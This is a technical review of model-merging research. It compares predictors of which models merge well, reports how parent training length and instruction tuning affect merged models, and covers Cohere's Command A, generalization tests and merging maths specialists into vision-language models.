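Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, argue that mergeability is not a property of a single model. They fine-tuned two sizes of CLIP on 20 image tasks and merged all 190 pairs with five methods. For each pair, they computed 28 measures from task vectors, activations and gradients, then fitted a weighted sum of them to predict average retention. To test the predictions, they left out every pair involving one task, fitted the sum on the rest, and repeated this for each task.

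On held-out pairs, the correlation between predicted and actual retention ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the method and the model, so the predictions accounted for between a fifth and a half of the variation in retention. No single measure worked for every method. On the larger model, the similarity of the parents' activations had a correlation of 0.57 with retention under TSV-Merge and −0.08 under TIES. The cosine similarity of the task vectors, the easiest measure to compute, never had a correlation with retention above 0.09.

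A large distance between the parents' gradients was the most consistent warning sign, and it predicted a worse merge for all five methods. A gradient shows how a model's loss would respond to a further change in its weights. Leaving out the gradient measures lowered the average correlation by 0.15 on one model and 0.13 on the other, more than leaving out any other kind of measure.

On the larger model, plain averaging, TSV-Merge and DARE had the same five most important measures for predicting merge success, while task arithmetic and TIES shared a different five. When merging two models, plain averaging and task arithmetic differ only in the coefficient, so changing the coefficient alone can change which measures predict success. A predictor tuned at one coefficient may not work at another.

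These results do not refute those of Rahamim and colleagues. The 28 measures do not include the base model's accuracy on the task, which was Rahamim and colleagues' main predictor, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure how much of the variation is due to the individual model, regardless of its partner. Zhou and colleagues' pairs also merged well. On the larger CLIP model, average retention was 0.96 for plain averaging and 0.98 for TSV-Merge, so the predictor mostly ranked good merges against slightly better ones. Both effects may be real, since an adapter can be robust in general and still do better with certain partners or methods.

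### COMPASS and the choice of base model

COMPASS (compatibility assessment score) is a predictor that needs no training on past merges. Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, designed it to rank pairs of models before anyone combines them. For merging, it multiplies two numbers:

- *Ease* measures how similarly the two parents group images. For each of 2,048 test images, it compares the ten images that each parent places nearest, and takes the average share that both lists contain.
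- *Ceiling* measures how unusual the base model is. It is 1 minus the average overlap between the base model's neighbour lists and those of other pretrained models.

They fine-tuned 14 pretrained image models on the eight tasks of the standard CLIP suite and averaged every pair of fine-tuned models that shared a base, making 392 merges. COMPASS had a correlation of 0.70 with retention, compared with 0.25 for centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of how similar two networks' activations are overall. Pairs above the median on both ease and ceiling had an average retention of 0.84, compared with 0.35 for pairs below it on both.

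Most of this success comes from telling base models apart. In these merges, 74% of the variation in retention was between base models rather than between pairs of tasks. Among pairs with the same base, the median correlation was only 0.28, and for one base it was negative. The prediction is therefore much less useful than the headline figure suggests for a developer who has already chosen a base and wants to know which tasks will combine. Comparing the parents on images from their own two tasks raised the median correlation to 0.44.

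The main results used handwritten digits as test images for every pair. With images from all eight tasks, the correlation for ease alone fell from 0.67 to 0.42. The theory behind ease concerns models that train towards each other. Averaging weights involves no such training, so the support for COMPASS in merging is empirical.

COMPASS's results also differ sharply from those of Zhou and colleagues, who studied similar models and found that plain averages of two CLIP parents kept 96% of the parents' accuracy. In COMPASS, CLIP-style models made up much of the low-scoring groups. For COMPASS, Gröger and colleagues trained all the weights, with randomly initialized classifiers, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for 20 epochs. Ilharco and colleagues had found that high learning rates hurt merged models more than their parents, so the training recipe may explain much of the difference. If so, the base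 models that COMPASS ranks lowest might merge well after gentler fine-tuning.

### The size of the weight changes

The weight measures that failed in Cao and colleagues' test were all ratios or angles, which ignore how large the changes are. Lee and colleagues kept the size. At each weight, they compute the variance of the parents' task-vector entries, which is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. If Ī is the mean variance over the weights, K is the number of parents and c is the multiplier on the averaged task vector, the score is

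c × √(Ī / K).

In the earlier four-weight example, the variances are 0.0156, 0.0225, 0.0025 and 0.0400, with a mean of 0.0202. For a plain average, K is 2 and c is 1, so the score is 0.10. Making both task vectors ten times as long would multiply the score by ten, but leave their cosine similarity and the number of sign conflicts unchanged. (In practice, Lee and colleagues first shrink all the task vectors to the length of the shortest.)

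The score was tested on 22 merges from four families of language models. Seven of the merges performed well below the base model. A threshold on the score caught five of these seven and flagged none of the 15 harmless merges. Contrary to expectation, sign conflict was higher in the merges that worked. One possible reason is that two unrelated updates disagree in sign at about half of all weights, but do little damage when they are small.

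The researchers then fixed the threshold and predicted the results of 14 more merges before testing them. Twelve predictions were right. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with results already known, but a low score does not guarantee a good merge, since two merges in the first set failed despite low scores. Calculating the score needs no data and takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor for a 7B model.

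### Longer specialisation

More fine-tuning usually makes a parent better at its own task, but also moves it further from the base model. Lee and colleagues further trained two copies of one model, one on Japanese web pages and the other on biomedical abstracts. At a fixed learning rate, the score for the pair grew roughly with the square root of the amount of text. Training at a higher rate improved both parents in their own fields but pushed the pair past the threshold, and their plain average performed far worse than the base model.

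Pari, Jelassi and Agrawal (2024), in *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on maths and another on code, then tested combinations of the two on problems that needed both skills. As fine-tuning continued, the combined model's loss fell quickly and then slowly rose, even though both fine-tuned models were still improving. Over the same period, the two models' activations grew less similar. They mixed the outputs of the models' layers rather than their weights, so the result is only indirect evidence about weight merging.

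*From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) found the same rise and fall with actual weight merges. Image parents averaged 88.4% after 256 training steps and 90.0% after 2,048, but merges of the 256-step parents were more accurate than merges of the 2,048-step parents. The difference was about 3 points with task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, and about 1 point with methods based on singular value decomposition. In language tasks, the longer training raised the parents' average score from 78.2% to 81.9% but lowered the merged models' scores by at least 2.4 points with every method. T5 models with 220 million to 3 billion parameters all merged best after an intermediate number of training steps.

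How long parents should train before merging may depend on the merging method. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) varied how long language-model parents trained, relative to the point where each did best on validation data. Plain averaging worked better with parents that had stopped early, consistent with the 2025 results. TIES improved when parents trained past their best point, though only slightly when applied after DARE. TIES discards the smaller weight changes, which may protect it from some of the effects of long training, but that would not explain why it got worse in the earlier experiments.

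### What to check before merging

The studies differ in what they merge and in what they count as success, which accounts for some of their disagreement.

| Study | Parents | Models per merge | Measure of success | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Language models and LoRA adapters | 2 or 8 | Score relative to parent | Hidden-state distance |
| Rahamim and colleagues | LoRA adapters | 11 or 51 | Score after merging | Base model's knowledge |
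| Zhou and colleagues | CLIP image classifiers | 2 | Score relative to parents | Gradient distance, with other measures |
| Gröger and colleagues | 14 kinds of image model | 2 | Score relative to parents | Shared neighbours and base model |
| Lee and colleagues | Mostly public language models | 2 to 8 | Score relative to base model | Size of weight variance |

For two or three models, the most reliable check is to build the merge and test it on a few hundred held-out examples per task, since the arithmetic takes little compute. Prediction is more useful when there are many candidates. A collection of 64 adapters contains 2,016 pairs and over 4 billion groups of eight, but comparing hidden states requires running only 64 models.

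It makes sense to check the size of the task vectors first, because this requires no data. A parent that has moved much further from the base model than the others may merge badly, and so may a pair with a high variance score. Lee and colleagues' threshold for this score may not hold for a new model family or coefficient, so it helps to compare the score with those of merges from the same base that are known to work. A low rate of sign conflict is not good evidence that a merge will work.

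Developers can also measure the base model's score on each task to see how much of a parent's ability depends on its task vector. Merging can lower scores most on tasks where the base model does badly. Running all the parents on the same small set of prompts can then reveal one whose hidden states are far from the others'. Before dropping that parent, the developer should check whether the difference comes only from its answer labels or prompt format.

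Developers who train their own parent models can save several checkpoints and try merging the earlier ones. They may also be able to forecast merging problems during training. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MergeProbe, a method that uses the first few percent of training to estimate how well LoRA adapters will retain their performance after merging. MergeProbe measures how well the adapters' updates and gradients align and how much they disturb shared representations, then recommends merging, reweighting, pruning or keeping the adapters separate.

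A trial merge should use the method and coefficient intended for the final model, since both can change which pairs merge well. Evaluators should compare its scores with those of the parent, the base model, and a model that always gives the most common answer. For QQP, the third comparison would have revealed the constant answers immediately. For WNLI, a score of 9 out of 71 was reason to check the labels.

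## What merged language models gain and lose

Researchers may call a merge successful if it keeps each parent's skill, beats every parent on a broad set of tests, or can do tasks that need two parents' skills at once. In the invented scores below, the merge keeps its parents' skills fairly well but can barely combine them.

| | Maths in English | Reading in Thai | Maths in Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
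| Base model | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Maths parent | 80 | 44 | 40 |
| Thai parent | 46 | 80 | 38 |
| Merge | 72 | 70 | 42 |
| Model trained on both datasets | 79 | 78 | 60 |

The merge has a retention of 0.90 in maths and 0.88 in Thai. Its average score on the two tests is 71, compared with 62 and 63 for its parents, although the maths parent is better at maths and the Thai parent is better at Thai. A merge of specialists can easily get a higher average than its parents because each specialist is weak outside its field. On maths problems written in Thai, the merge is only slightly better than its parents and far behind a model trained on both datasets together.

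Each claim therefore needs its own comparison. The standard for a kept skill is the parent that learned it, and the base model's score shows how much of the skill the merge could have lost. The standard for general tests is the base model or the best single parent, whichever scores higher, since anyone could use either without merging. For combined skills, the merge should at least beat the base model and both parents, and a jointly trained model indicates how much better the merge could have been.

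### Keeping each parent's skill

In *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained five parents from each of eight base models, one each for instruction following, maths, multilingual understanding, coding and safety. The bases were two Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, each in a pretrained version and an instruction-tuned version already trained to follow requests.

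The researchers merged each set of five with eight methods, one of them in two versions. The table covers plain averaging, task arithmetic and Localize-and-Stitch, an earlier method by several of the same researchers. Localize-and-Stitch learns which weights matter most for each task, copies only the changes to those weights onto the base model, and averages the changes where tasks share weights. The general score covers six tests outside the parents' specialities, including trivia, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and is relative to the base model's score.

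| Base model | Retention, average | Retention, task arithmetic | Retention, Localize-and-Stitch | General score, average | General score, task arithmetic | General score, Localize-and-Stitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.664 | 0.703 | 0.768 | 0.993 | 0.910 | 0.963 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruct | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.904 | 1.025 | 1.016 | 1.003 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.570 | 0.729 | 0.746 | 0.973 | 0.884 | 0.923 |
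| Llama-3.2-3B, instruct | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.961 | 0.933 | 0.893 | 0.937 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.811 | 0.848 | 0.917 | 0.774 | 0.685 | 0.749 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 0.886 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.856 | 0.919 | 0.842 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.894 | 0.911 | 0.927 | 0.795 | 0.752 | 0.733 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruct | 0.983 | 1.046 | 1.001 | 0.931 | 1.000 | 0.874 |

All three methods kept more of the parents' scores when the base model was instruction-tuned. He and colleagues suggest that parents made from such a base stay closer together because they share more of their training. But an instruction-tuned model also scores higher before any further fine-tuning, which by itself raises retention. On Gemma-2-9B, retention was above 1. The skills may have helped one another, or fine-tuning may have harmed an already well-trained model, making the parents easier to beat.

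Retention was also higher on the larger pretrained models. He and colleagues write that merges of pretrained 8B and 9B models consistently recover over 90% of the parents' performance, but in their detailed results for Llama-3.1-8B, only the two versions of Localize-and-Stitch exceed 0.90. The other seven merges range from 0.79 to 0.85.

Merges of the larger pretrained models kept more of their parents' skills but lost far more general ability. Plain averaging lowered the general score of the 2B and 3B models by less than 3% and that of the 8B and 9B models by more than 20%. The experiment cannot separate the effect of size on general ability from that of training, because the researchers fine-tuned the larger models at five times the learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁵) and added reinforcement learning to their maths training. A higher rate generally moves the weights further and, as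 noted earlier, harms merges more than parents, which makes the larger models' high retention of skills more impressive.

He et al. also trained models on all five skills together. These models generally did better than the merges on the trained skills but often lost more of the base model's other abilities. Joint training takes about as much computation as training five separate parents, so a team that has all the data saves little by merging. Choosing the merge settings takes further computation. Task arithmetic needed 10 trial merges and TIES needed 30, each validated separately, and on a 3B model this testing made TIES and DARE the slowest of all the methods.

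### Larger models and more parents

Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) tested the widest range of model sizes in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, which has the same first author as the TIES paper. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM-2 models, with 1 to 64 billion parameters, on eight kinds of task, including summarising, sentiment analysis and answering questions. They did the same with instruction-tuned versions, whose earlier training had excluded those tasks. They then merged two, four, six or eight parents with four methods. For merges of fewer than eight, they used three random selections of parents. The table gives retention with all eight parents.

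| Model size | Pretrained, average | Pretrained, task arithmetic | Pretrained, joint training | Instruct, average | Instruct, task arithmetic | Instruct, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 8B | 0.32 | 0.42 | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 24B | 0.27 | 0.46 | 1.20 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 64B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

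Starting from an instruction-tuned model mattered more than size. Under task arithmetic, a 1B merge built from an instruction-tuned model kept 86% of its parents' performance, while a 64B merge built from a model without instruction tuning kept 67%. Size also helped within each group, though not with every method. Among the instruction-tuned models, task arithmetic, with its tuned coefficient, did better at 24B than at 1B, but plain averaging did worse.

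The number of parents mattered much less when the base model was instruction-tuned. Going from two parents to eight lowered task arithmetic's retention from 0.91 to 0.86 on the 1B instruct model and from 0.66 to 0.39 on the pretrained version. (The paper's text attributes these figures to the 8B models, but they match the 1B results in its tables.) As with MergeBench, some of this stability could come from skills the instruction-tuned model already had.

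At 64B, all four methods had a retention of 0.93 on the instruction-tuned model with eight parents. Yadav and colleagues conclude that simple averaging may be enough for large, well-trained models. That conclusion is reasonable for a single 64B model, though their comparison does not include the subspace methods. The model trained jointly on the combined data reached 0.99, about six points higher in relative performance than the best merges.

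### Command A, a production model built by merging

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a 111-billion-parameter commercial model that went through two rounds of merging. Cohere first trained a general instruction-following model, then made six experts from it for code, safety, maths, multilingual work, long documents, and answers based on retrieved documents. It merged the six and used the result as the starting point for six new experts, this time trained by reinforcement learning. After merging the new experts, it trained the merged model further on people's preferences to improve its style and repair faults that merging had introduced.

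The merges were weighted averages whose coefficients summed to 1, so giving one expert more influence meant giving another less. Merging in several steps still produces a weighted average of the original experts. For example, merging two code models equally and then merging the result equally with a maths model gives each code model a quarter of the weight and the maths model half. The developers could therefore trace how much each expert contributed even after several steps, and could rebalance the skills without retraining.

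Making the experts compatible took more effort than choosing a merging formula. Some experts used special tokens, such as those marking a call to a software tool, that other experts had never trained on. Cohere first tried taking the weights for those tokens only from experts that had trained them. It got much better results by training the tokens in the shared starting model and then merging their weights like all the others. Starting from a model that could already handle long documents also helped preserve that ability, which later training tended to damage.

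The developers looked for conflicts by building merges that left out one expert at a time. For example, if code scores rise when the safety expert is missing, that expert is probably interfering with code. Cohere reduced such conflicts by giving every expert a little data from the other fields. Small formatting differences in this shared data between experts could also cause interference, so consistency between experts mattered more than making each one as strong as possible. This fits the suspicion that mismatched answer labels caused some of the apparent collapses on GLUE.

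Cohere found evaluation to be the main bottleneck, since testing a merge on dozens of benchmarks takes much longer than computing it. The finished model scored 80.0 on the MATH benchmark and 86.2 on the coding test MBPP+. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, scored 68.5 and 86.5. These results show that merging can be part of a competitive production process. They don't measure how much of the original models' abilities survived merging, because the finished model was trained further after its last merge.

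### Beating the base model on general tests

In MergeBench and the PaLM-2 study, researchers merged models they had trained for distinct tasks. Hitit and colleagues instead used twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. They deliberately chose a mix, including models for Italian, finance, smart-home control and formal proofs. They wanted to see whether a developer could improve the original model's general ability by merging whatever fine-tuned versions already existed.

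They merged groups of 2 to 12 parents, with 15 random groups at each size below 12, and averaged accuracy over 16 standard tests. Most of these tests use multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science, medicine and common sense. The table gives the mean difference from the base model in percentage points, averaged over the four bases. Subspace Boosting works on top of another method, so it appears twice.

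| Method | 2 parents | 6 parents | 12 parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.31 | +0.36 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Only 12 of the 48 individual parent models beat their base model, and the average parent scored 1.11 points below it. Yet every task-arithmetic merge of six or more parents in the sample beat its base model. The gains were small, ranging from 0.74 to 1.56 points across the four base models when twelve parents were merged, though there was only one such merge per base model.

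#### Summing or averaging

The method that succeeded here was a plain average of the twelve parents. The paper's main text gives the usual formula for task arithmetic, with a coefficient of 1 for every task vector. But according to the appendix, the merging software divided the sum of the task vectors by the number of parents, so each coefficient was actually 1/12.

Averaging the parents' task vectors moves the merge less far from the base model than summing them does. Hitit and colleagues found that these vectors were nearly perpendicular. The average of twelve perpendicular vectors of equal length is 0.29 times as long as one of them, and their sum is 3.5 times as long. The average therefore changes the base model less than any single parent's fine-tuning did. Averaging may help because it preserves changes the parents share and greatly shrinks those unique to each parent.

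The small step also explains why the choice of coefficient seemed not to matter. Multiplying the averaged update by anything from 0.1 to 1.9 hardly changed accuracy, because even 1.9 gave each parent a coefficient of only 0.16. Accuracy dropped considerably at 10, which gave each parent a coefficient of 0.83. When Hitit and colleagues summed the task vectors instead of averaging them, accuracy fell quickly as the coefficient rose.

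#### Why the subspace methods may have lost

TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the weights much further from the base model than task arithmetic, TIES and Model Stock did. The straight-line distance was often between 100 and 300 on the two smaller models and above 300 on the two larger ones, compared with generally below 50 for the other three methods.

The formulas explain much of this. TSV-Merge combines the strongest parts of the task matrices without dividing by the number of parent models. If those parts hold half of each matrix's squared size, merging twelve equally long task vectors gives an update 2.4 times as long as one of them and more than eight times as long as their average. Iso-C levels the singular values, which can shorten a matrix but never lengthen it. Its updates were several times longer than the averaged ones, so it must have started from a sum of the task matrices.

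For perpendicular task vectors, going from two parents to twelve makes their sum about 2.4 times as long and shrinks their average by the same factor. This matches the results, where averaging improved with more parents while TSV-Merge and Iso-C got steadily worse.

Hitit and colleagues suggest that moving too far from the base model caused the losses, but they tested both subspace methods, TSV-Merge and Iso-C, only at a coefficient of 1. With a smaller coefficient, these methods might have done as well as plain averaging, or they might only have returned to the base model's score. For TIES, they searched over coefficients, and the best was 0.1, the smallest in the range, which left the merged model close to the base model. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using the subspace methods at full strength on a mixed set of public models, but weaker evidence about how the methods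 compare when each uses a suitable coefficient.

#### Comparison with the best parent

The paper's claim that task arithmetic beat the best single parent on three of the four base models does not hold up, because the parent used for comparison cannot have been the best. On Qwen3 4B, that parent scored 54.5, but nine of the twelve parents scored higher, and three of those also beat the base model's 55.3. Eight parents beat the comparison parent on Qwen3 8B, and two did on each Llama model. The results show an improvement over the base model, but they leave open whether testing the twelve parents and keeping the best one would have worked better.

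On Llama 3.1 8B, the merge of all twelve parents scored 0.58 points below the comparison parent, which was not the strongest of the twelve. Testing twelve models takes about as much work as testing twelve merges, so a developer who wants general ability should score the parents first.

#### What the average leaves out

The 16 tests do not measure most of the parents' specialities. A merge could lose all its skill at writing formal proofs or controlling a smart home without lowering its average, so the one-point gain doesn't show whether merges keep their parents' specialist skills. The researchers also tested the models without a chat template, the fixed layout of markers and roles used in training chat models. This is common practice for such tests, but it could lower the scores of parents that depend heavily on the template and make the merges look better by comparison.

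A smaller experiment came closer to testing whether specialities conflict. For each of the two Qwen3 models, Hitit and colleagues merged three medical parents, then three maths parents, then all six. On the 8B model, the six-parent merge did about as well in each field as the three-parent merges. On the 4B model, the same held for task arithmetic and TIES, but Iso-C and boosted task arithmetic showed larger differences. Adding a second field did little harm in most cases. However, the experiment compared merges only with one another, so it did not measure how much skill the three-parent merges had already lost.

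The general gain may also depend heavily on the parents. In MergeBench, plain averaging of five parents lowered the general score of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B by 14%, while Hitit and colleagues' average of twelve raised the same model's score by 1.56 points. The two studies used different parents, and MergeBench's tests had more free-form answers. Averaging twelve parents instead of five also changes the weights less. Whether averaging will improve a model is therefore uncertain until developers test it on the abilities they care about.

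In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, Sigrist and Waldis (2025) merged the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with either its maths or its coding version and tested the results on reasoning, science and maths. Most merges scored between their two parents. SLERP did best, followed by plain averaging and task arithmetic, while TIES and DARE with TIES often did worse than both parents. On a general test, a score between the parents is a poor outcome because the better parent would score higher. The merge can still be worthwhile if it is more balanced across the skills its user needs.

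### Tasks that need two skills

Someone who only wants to keep several skills could store all the parent models and choose the right one for each request. Merging offers more if the merged model has an ability that no parent has. *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization* (Tam, Kant and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training each parent on one task in one language, then evaluating the merged model on new pairings of task and language.

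Their language experiment used five copies of mT5-XL, a multilingual text-to-text model. Each was trained on one task in one language: answering questions in English, summarising in Thai, judging whether one Arabic text follows from another, telling apart the meanings of German words, or deciding whether a given passage answers a Korean question. They then tested the merged model on new combinations, such as answering questions in Thai. The question-answering model had been trained only in English, and the Thai model only to summarise. If skills add up like task vectors, the merged model should be able to answer questions in Thai without any new examples.

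Most merging methods scored below the original pretrained model on the new pairings of task and language. The methods that best kept the parents' skills also tended to do worse on these pairings. RegMean kept those skills best, along with MaTS, a related method that solves a larger system of equations to match the parents. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning ties a task to its language. A parent that learns to answer questions from English examples also learns to write English, and a merge that reproduces the parent faithfully would also answer in English.

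Merging worked better on images than on language. Tam and colleagues trained 24 copies of an image classifier, each on one category in one visual style, such as sketches of fruit or photographs of tools. They then merged the copies and tested the results on each category in the other styles. Some merged models did better on these new combinations than both the original model and a jointly trained one. In image generation, many merged models beat the jointly trained one on both the new combinations and the trained ones. The language test was probably much harder, because English and Thai share neither vocabulary nor script, whereas much of what a model learns from photographs of birds also applies to drawings of them.

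In the image experiments, as more parent models were merged, scores on the trained combinations fell and scores on new ones rose, until both levelled off at around ten parents. More parents bring more interference, but they also cover more categories and styles. Within a single merging method, the setting that worked best on the trained combinations usually worked well on new ones, which helps developers who lack examples of the combined task. In the language experiment, however, choosing between methods by their scores on the trained tasks could have led to a worse choice.

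#### Unseen tasks in the PaLM-2 study

Yadav and colleagues also tested their merges on tasks that none of the parents had learned, such as completing sentences and working out whom a pronoun refers to. These tasks test generalisation more broadly than tasks that pair two particular skills. The table compares task arithmetic using eight parents with joint training on the same eight kinds of task. A score of 1 matches the base model's performance.

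| Model size | Pretrained, merge | Pretrained, joint training | Instruct, merge | Instruct, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 8B | 1.00 | 1.62 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| 24B | 1.08 | 1.51 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 64B | 1.35 | 1.72 | 1.09 | 1.05 |

Every merge here at least matched its base model, which is better than the merges did on Tam and colleagues' new language pairings. With task arithmetic, the merge generalised better than the jointly trained model only for the instruction-tuned 64B model, and by just 0.04, although the paper highlights that large merges can do so. The two methods tied for the 24B instruct model, and joint training won in the other six cases, sometimes by a wide margin. For the instruction-tuned 64B model, the merge's score rose steadily from 1.00 with two parents to 1.09 with eight, so adding parents improved performance on new tasks even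 though it lowered performance on the old ones.

Kumar and colleagues' combination of a maths and a coding model, described earlier, also hints that skills can reinforce each other. However, it mixed the models' outputs rather than their weights, and ordinary coding tests do not isolate problems that need both skills. A convincing test of weight merging would use such problems, show that each parent model fails on many of them, and compare the merged model with a jointly trained model of the same size.

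### Reasoning models and answer length

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, usually as a result of reinforcement learning. Several experiments suggest that this training does not prevent merging. ResMerge matched the best of three such parents. In MergeBench, the larger maths parents had gone through reinforcement learning and the other four parents had not, yet average retention was at least 0.79 with every method. Cohere's second merge combined six experts all trained by reinforcement learning, but they had started from the same merged model.

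Merging a reasoning model with an ordinary one may change the length of its answers as well as their accuracy, and longer answers take more compute to generate. A merge that scores 76% with 2,000 tokens per answer might be more useful than a parent that scores 80% with 8,000. To compare them fairly, an evaluator should report the average answer length beside the score and run both models with the same token limit. It also helps to count the answers that the limit cut off, because the scoring program will mark them wrong even if the reasoning was sound.

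### Information inside the merged model

Sigrist and Waldis tested their merged Qwen2.5 models' answers and also examined what the models represent internally. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the text, such as a word's grammatical role, from a model's hidden states. If a probe succeeds, the states contain that information in an accessible form. Their benchmark has more than 160 probing tasks, covering word structure, sentence structure, meaning, reasoning and discourse.

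Merging looked more successful in the probes than in the models' answers. Merged models often scored higher than both parents on word and sentence structure, and nearly every method produced this result when combining the instruction-tuned and maths models. The effect was weaker with the coding model. Differences were also small for meaning, reasoning and discourse, which are closer to what the ordinary tests measure. Probe scores ranked the models in a noticeably different order from test scores.

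One interpretation is that the merged model contains information from both parents that it cannot fully use. A probe is trained separately, so it can learn to use a representation that the rest of the network handles badly. The probes also use only the last layer, and their scores could rise merely because merging made some features easier to separate linearly. Higher probe scores therefore cannot replace testing the model's answers. They do suggest that a little further training may recover some of the performance a merge loses. If so, a low test score does not necessarily mean that the parents' knowledge is gone.

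## Adding a language model's skills to a vision-language model

Written maths problems with worked solutions are plentiful, but images paired with step-by-step reasoning are scarce, and vision-language models often reason less well than text-only models of similar size. Merging offers a way to borrow the missing skill. If a text-only specialist in maths, coding or long reasoning shares a base with the language backbone, a developer can merge the two in four steps:

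1. Find the language model from which both descend.
2. Subtract its weights from those of the backbone and the specialist, which gives a vision task vector τ_V and a specialist task vector τ_S.
3. Scale the two task vectors and add them to the base model.
4. Load the result into the vision-language model, leaving its vision encoder and projector unchanged.

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ_Vτ_V + λ_Sτ_S

*Bring Reason to Vision* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the coefficients sum to 1, so the merge is a weighted average of the two backbones. The usual weights are λ_V = 0.9 and λ_S = 0.1, which remove a tenth of what the vision-language model's backbone learned from images. *FRISM* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping λ_V at 1 and adding a fraction of the specialist's task vector.

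### What can go wrong at each step

Merging software may not detect that two models come from different bases. The appendix of *Bring Reason to Vision* lists a Llama 3 maths model among the specialists for Idefics2, whose language model comes from Mistral 7B. This is probably a mistake in the list, but the merge would run because the inner matrices of the two language models have the same dimensions.

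A specialist may also descend from the right base model indirectly, through an intermediate model. In *Can MLLMs Absorb Math Reasoning Abilities from LLMs as Free Lunch?*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) merged the maths model ToRA-Code-7B into LLaVA-1.5-7B. LLaVA's backbone comes from Llama 2, but ToRA-Code comes from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 with further training on code. Subtracting Llama 2 from ToRA-Code therefore gives a task vector that contains Code Llama's extra training as well as the maths training. The same mismatch made DARE fail on WizardCoder. Hu and colleagues found that the specialist's weight changes were much larger than LLaVA's and attributed this to the gap between text and vision models, but Code Llama's extra training may account for part of the difference.

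The two models' vocabularies often differ because a vision-language model needs extra tokens to mark where an image goes. The safest choice is to keep the vision-language model's token table and output layer and merge only the layers in between. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) does this, and also leaves the normalisation weights and biases out of the merge. Some vision-language models add layers to the backbone to read image features, which shifts the numbering of later layers. For these models, a merging script should match layers by role rather than by number.

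Finally, a merge can fail if the backbone has already moved far from the base model, or if the merge itself moves it too far. The projector learned to translate image features for one particular backbone, and nobody retrains it after the merge. The merged model can misread images even when it is still fluent in text, so text-only tests are a poor check.

### Gains and losses in Bring Reason to Vision

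Chen and colleagues merged maths and reasoning specialists into several vision-language models. Their main experiments used LLaVA-NeXT-8B, which is built on Llama 3. The most successful specialists were two versions of Dart-Math, a model trained on worked maths solutions. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed after merging. MathVista mixes maths questions with general questions about images. MathVerse presents the same problems in several forms, from mostly text to only an image. The Idefics2 column shows the best of five specialists.

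| Test | LLaVA-NeXT-8B + Dart-Math | Idefics2-8B + MAmmoTH-1 | InternVL2-76B + Dart-Math | Qwen2-VL-7B + Qwen2-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, maths questions | +3.5 | +0.9 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| MathVista, general questions | −3.0 | +1.5 | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| MathVerse, all forms | +3.6 | +1.0 | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| MathVerse, mostly text | +4.8 | +1.6 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| MathVerse, image only | +1.4 | +1.1 | +3.3 | −0.2 |
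| MMStar, maths questions | +3.6 | +1.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| DynaMath | +1.8 | +1.4 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| MathVision | +1.0 | −0.3 | +1.6 | +0.6 |

After the merge, LLaVA improved on every maths test, mostly on problems given mainly in the text. But it lost nearly as much on MathVista's general questions as it gained on the maths ones, so its overall MathVista score rose only from 37.4% to 38.0%. Chen and colleagues also used MathVista to choose the merging coefficient, which slightly favours the merge on that test.

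The other models gained much less. All five specialists lowered Idefics2's MathVision score, one of them by 5.3 points, and Qwen2-VL's performance barely changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models had already seen a lot of maths text in training. That is plausible, so the LLaVA result is weak evidence of what merging would do for a recent model.

The gains seem to come as much from working problems out step by step as from knowledge of maths. After merging with Dart-Math, LLaVA's answers to geometry and algebra questions became at least two and a half times as long, and accuracy rose most on the kinds of question where answers lengthened most. When Chen and colleagues instead merged LLaVA with a Llama 3 model they had fine-tuned on logic puzzles, its MathVerse score rose by 3.4 points, almost as much as with Dart-Math, but its MathVision score fell by 2.6 points. Prompting the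 unmerged model to reason step by step may recover some of the gain, so tests of such a merge should include that comparison.

Changing the merging method did not help much. TIES scored within a point of the weighted average on both tests that Chen and colleagues used for this comparison. The two DARE versions scored about three points higher on MathVision, but their scores on the mostly-text form of MathVerse were 21.7% and 22.7%, below the unmerged model's 25.9%.

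### Which layers hold perception and reasoning

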